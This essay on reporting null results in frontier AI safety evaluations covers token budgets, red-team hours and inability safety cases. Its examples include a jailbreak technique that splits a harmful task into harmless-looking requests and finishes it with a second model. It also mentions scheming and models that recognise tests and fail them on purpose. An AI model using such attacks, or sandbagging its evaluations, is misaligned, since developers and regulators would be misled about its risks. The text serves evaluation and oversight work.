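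Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company can release a model externally only after comparing it with *critical capability levels*, the levels at which a model could pose severe risks, and finding the result acceptable. The company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the "alert threshold" for any of these levels. It also published a safety case, a structured argument that its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming (secretly working against their developers), and expected this argument to hold into the near future. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers could not tell whether the case had influenced the decision to release Gemini 2.5 or was only research. Without knowing that, nobody can judge whether its tests were large enough, and "the near future" does not specify when to repeat them.

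A developer can make up for a small test budget by setting the alert threshold below the dangerous level, but only if the gap between the two is larger than the gain from a bigger budget. In AISI's example, the larger budget added 25 points. Suppose the dangerous level is a 20% success rate with 50 million tokens, and the developer tests with 2 million. A model with the same gain could score zero in the small test and still exceed the dangerous level with the larger budget. The developer can't set the threshold low enough to catch that model, because a score can't fall below zero, so the developer has to run the longer test.

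## How should "no violation found" be reported?

Readers can judge a "no violation found" result only if the search budget appears next to it. Some recent safety reports give budgets in their detailed sections but omit them from the sentences most people will read.

### What developers publish now

In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The table shows the limits Anthropic states for six tests of cyber abilities, biology and safeguards. The turn limit for ExploitBench comes from a separate description by Anthropic.

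| Test | Goal | Stated limits | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn flaws in a browser component into working attacks | 300 turns | 410 runs |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws in many kinds of software into working attacks | 2 hours and 6 hours | 869 problems |
| RNA design | Design RNA sequences that score well on an unknown measurement | 1 million tokens, 2 hours of tool use, a GPU | 8 attempts |
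| Virus shells | Predict which altered virus shells will assemble | 2 million tokens, 24 hours of tool use, one H100 GPU | 8 attempts per condition |
| Automated attacker | Get the model to help with cyberattacks | 400 calls to the model | 8 runs per model |
| Human testers from Trajectory Labs | Get the model to help with cyberattacks | About 74 hours | Over 6,500 requests |

Mythos 5.1 produced working attacks in 222 of the 410 ExploitBench runs, so it is clearly capable of them, and the turn limit affects only how often it succeeds. ExploitGym reports results at two time limits, which gives readers two points on the curve of success against time.

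Anthropic reports the tokens, time and hardware for the biology tests, but not how many attempts reached a limit. In the virus-shell test, Anthropic told the model to keep improving its answer until it was confident that more work wouldn't help. If most attempts stopped for that reason, a larger budget alone might have changed little, but if most ran out of tokens, the scores are only lower bounds.

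In a second version of the RNA test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight earlier reports to learn from and raised the limits to 2 million tokens and 24 hours. The model did better on every measure. Because both changed at once, the results don't show how much of the gain came from the larger budget.

Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak, and no working attack that used Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, one of which Anthropic decided its policy allowed. In the other ten, the testers had split a task into requests that each looked harmless, and four of these ended in a working attack after a second, weaker model supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as much without Fable 5.1's help. But a real attacker can also use two models, so Trajectory Labs found either no violations or four in its 74 hours, depending on whether attacks that needed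 a second model count.

Anthropic reports overall that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. Its framework defines a critical jailbreak as one that is easy to discover, easy to turn into an attack and effective on many tasks, so a universal method that took experts 500 hours to find might not qualify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 has nearly the same sentence in its executive summary, without the number of hours or attempts spent on testing.

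Stated budgets can also be wrong. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May and six days later corrected the budget for one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget".

OpenAI's main cyber result for GPT-6 Astra is a positive finding. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The case for releasing the model therefore depends on its safeguards and, in turn, on how hard testers tried to break them. OpenAI's system card (2026) also includes dated notes on changes to its evaluations, which help readers match a result to a version of a test.

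In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed and colleagues (2025) examined the reports on three older models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, but none gave a good list of the elicitation conditions, where a token limit would normally appear. These were among the most detailed reports of the time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that the level of detail varied much more across the industry, from quantitative results with human comparisons to minimal details and no numbers.

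### What published guidance asks for

Reed and colleagues used a checklist called STREAM. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist covers what a chemical or biological benchmark tests, how the developer ran it and how the results informed decisions.

The US standards agency NIST has drafted broader guidance, AI 800-2. NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes the practices as voluntary. Under the draft, evaluators first define their objectives and choose benchmarks that meet them. The draft focuses on capabilities, and Princeton researchers asked NIST to add reliability as a separate objective. That would help with null results, because a single run can easily miss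 a rare success.

NAAIMES, an international network of government testing bodies, published a best-practice document for automated tests in July 2026. The document doesn't cover red-teaming, agent evaluations or the interpretation of results, though it notes that many of its practices also suit agents. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test and document its metrics, data and protocol.

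Evaluators and laboratories have made more specific requests:

- AISI wants evaluators to report curves, and itself reports how reliably a model succeeds, and on how hard a task, at each budget.
- McFadyen and colleagues also ask for a curve, and for an explicit statement of choices such as how often a model may submit an answer.
- Anthropic asks for both the guaranteed allocation and the kill threshold.

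All of this guidance recommends that evaluators describe their method, and AISI and McFadyen and colleagues also say that a single score is not enough. But none of the three specific requests includes the share of runs that a limit cut off, or the conditions under which a result stops being valid. STREAM's first version, the NIST draft and the NAAIMES document also leave out red-teaming by people, so a company can't use them as a checklist for reporting 74 hours of failed attacks.

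### A minimum report

A short list of items would close most of these gaps. Each one prevents a particular mistake.

| What to report | Mistake that its absence allows |
|---|---|
| The exact property or task, and what counts as a violation | Readers take "no critical jailbreak" to mean "no jailbreak" |
| The version of the system, with its safeguards, tools and scaffold | Readers apply the result to a different system |
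| The search method, and the skill of whoever carried it out | A thousand weak attempts look like a thousand strong ones |
| Every limit, its unit and how the evaluators enforced it | Tests with the same stated limit allow different amounts of work |
| Numbers of proved, refuted and undecided cases, and of discarded runs | Timeouts vanish or count as safe |
| Why the runs stopped | A crash or an empty token budget looks like inability |
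| Results at several budgets | A score that is still rising looks like a ceiling |
| The result that would have changed the conclusion | The developer moves the line after seeing the score |
| When the result lapses | Readers rely on it after the model, the prices or the known attacks have changed |

The model version matters even within one system card. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 on biology mostly used an earlier snapshot that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Anthropic suspects that this snapshot's weaknesses were more pronounced than the released model's, and says this modestly lowers its confidence in the assessment.

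McFadyen and colleagues show how to describe limits. Their token budgets count input, output and hidden reasoning but exclude the tokens used by the model that grades the answers. Within those budgets, each reply could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens and 90 minutes. They reran every attempt that hit the 90-minute limit. If they had published only the total budget, readers would not know about the cap on reasoning and could not rule out that slow servers had caused some of the failures. Anthropic has noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers reply more slowly. It hasn't measured the effect, but the variation is a good reason to record when time-limited tests were run.

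Reports should list the model giving up as a separate reason for stopping. ExploitBench has a version in which the software prompts the model to continue if it stops too early and to finish when it nears the turn limit. Comparing results from this version with those from the ordinary one shows how many failures came from poor use of the budget.

Reports often don't state what result would have changed their conclusion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its newest model doesn't reach the higher of the company's two thresholds for biological risk, but asks what higher number would have crossed it.

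METR (2026) is a good example of a dated result. METR published its summary on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but dated the observations to 23 September and explained that they rest on access to the model and on information from Anthropic. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. It also referred readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information, so they know which of the two to rely on. METR disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has sometimes avoided that problem by publishing its reports independently of the developers.

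### Three claims, rewritten

The following claims and all their numbers are invented. The first comes from formal verification: "Verification found no counterexample for 95% of traffic signs." A full version would be:

> The verifier checked 480 images of traffic signs that the classifier labels correctly. It looked for a change of at most 2 (on a scale of 0 to 255) in each colour value that would alter the label. It proved that no such change exists for 391 images (81%), found one for 22 (5%) and left 67 (14%) undecided. Of the undecided runs, 58 reached the 300-second wall-clock limit and 9 ran out of memory. Each run had 8 processor cores and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Doubling the limit from 150 to 300 seconds had settled only 6 more images. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, so they do not cover rounding on the car's chip. All 22 counterexamples also work on that chip.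 The results will no longer apply if the company retrains the classifier.

The short claim was true, but it counted the 67 undecided images as safe.

The second claim is about a safeguard: "Experts spent 150 hours trying to break our chatbot's safeguards, and none succeeded." The full version is less flattering:

> Twelve paid testers, five of whom had broken other chatbots, spent 150 hours over ten working days looking for one method that would make the chatbot answer all ten questions in a set about attacking computer networks. They used the released chatbot, could see when a filter had blocked them and never lost their accounts. They didn't find such a method. Their best attempt worked on four of the ten questions and took 19 hours to develop. Testing stopped because the contract ended. By then the testers had tried 46 ideas, 14 of them for the first time in the last two days. Staff reread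 300 answers that the automatic grader had passed and found no mistakes. The result covers attackers of similar skill who spend about as long. It no longer applies once the company changes the model or its filters, or someone publishes a method that works on all ten questions.

A reader of the short claim would not learn that the safeguards failed on four questions, or that the testers were still coming up with new ideas when their time ran out.

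The third claim is about capability: "The model is unable to carry out a full attack on a company network."

In ten attempts, the model never completed a simulated 25-step attack. It had a command line, a file for notes and automatic summaries of its earlier work. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, including input and hidden reasoning, and no time limit. On average, the model had completed 9 steps after 25 million tokens, 11 after 50 million and 13 after 100 million. Seven attempts ran out of tokens, and the model stopped early in the other three. One further attempt crashed, and the evaluators replaced it. An attempt cost $38 on average. The developer had planned to add safeguards if any attempt succeeded. The result stops applying when there is a new version of the model or a better scaffold.

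"Unable" is too strong here because progress was still rising at the limit. Ten failures are also compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, and at that rate a success would cost only about $150 on average.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

A null result can still be part of a sound argument that a system is safe. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Arthur Goemans and colleagues set out how a developer could argue that a model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. This is known as an *inability argument*, and in simplified form it has four premises:

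1. The developer has identified the ways in which the model could cause unacceptable harm.
2. For each of these, the developer has chosen test tasks that a model capable of the harm would be able to do.
3. In the tests, the model performed about as well as it would for a real attacker.
4. The model failed the tasks.

If all four are true, the model can't cause the harm. The budget for each attempt supports the third premise, and the number of attempts affects how firmly the fourth holds. Neither supports the first two. If attackers have an easier route than the one in the test, a model may fail the test even with a billion tokens and still be dangerous.

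The third premise also depends on good tools, a suitable scaffold and a model that does its best. In its argument about misaligned models, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger, and that models may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Larger budgets could reduce the first doubt, but they would do little about a model that recognises a test and fails on purpose.

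Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the experts needed to develop new biological weapons is also an inability argument. It is based on weaknesses that experts saw when they worked with the model, such as a lack of new ideas and overconfident plans, rather than on failed automated tests. The model passed the threshold that Anthropic had set for notable ability in the virus-shell test, and the lower of two such thresholds in the RNA test. Anthropic adds that gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". Reporting the number of hours would make that evidence easier to judge.

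In an exercise with Mythos 5.2, participants worked on research problems for 16 hours, and no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes. This is direct evidence about what people can do with the model in 16 hours. Someone planning a weapon might work on it full-time for a year, or about 2,000 hours. For a safety claim to cover that person, the developer needs a separate reason to think more time would not fix the plans.

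METR faced a similar gap when it tested Mythos 5.1 with ten business days of access. It concluded that the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but ten days is too short to try many such projects. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and found the model weaker than experts in two tests that require judgement. Its conclusion therefore depends on the premise that long research projects need the kind of judgement these tests measure. METR calls the conclusion tentative.

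### Cost, secrecy and the single number

Most of the items in the minimum report would add little to developers' costs, because evaluation software can record how many tokens each run used and how it ended. Developers could copy these figures into the report automatically, which might also prevent errors like the one in the Opus 4.8 card. Only the results at larger budgets are expensive. A university group that can't afford them can still publish a useful null result, provided it writes "failed with 2 million tokens" rather than "can't".

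Some details of a safety test could help attackers. *Issue Brief*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts information about biological safety tests into three tiers. Companies can publish the first tier, which covers their main findings, their analysis methods and the study's limitations. They share full threat models and in-depth evaluation methods only with trusted networks, and keep specific vulnerabilities and private data to themselves. Token limits, attempts and stopping reasons belong in the public tier, since knowing that a model had eight attempts with 2 million tokens each doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

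Other cases are harder because the number of hours a jailbreak took helps an attacker decide whether to try, and a rising curve shows that a bigger budget may succeed. A developer could publish a rough range and give government testers the exact figures. The Forum also allows the tier to depend on the results. There are good reasons to keep alarming findings secret, but if companies publish mostly reassuring ones, outsiders will overestimate how safe the models are. Companies could reduce this problem by listing every test they ran, including those whose results they withhold. METR did something similar for Mythos 5.1 when it disclosed that a source it could not name had made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities.

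Busy readers will still want one number, which should be the defensible figure that makes the system look least safe. For a verifier, that is the share of cases proved; for a safeguard, the attack success rate at the highest number of attempts; and for a dangerous task, the success rate at the largest budget. Stating the budget adds only a few words, as in "0 of 10 attempts at 100 million tokens, progress still rising". Anthropic's statement about Fable 5.1 could likewise mention that the testing included about 74 hours of attacks by one outside company.
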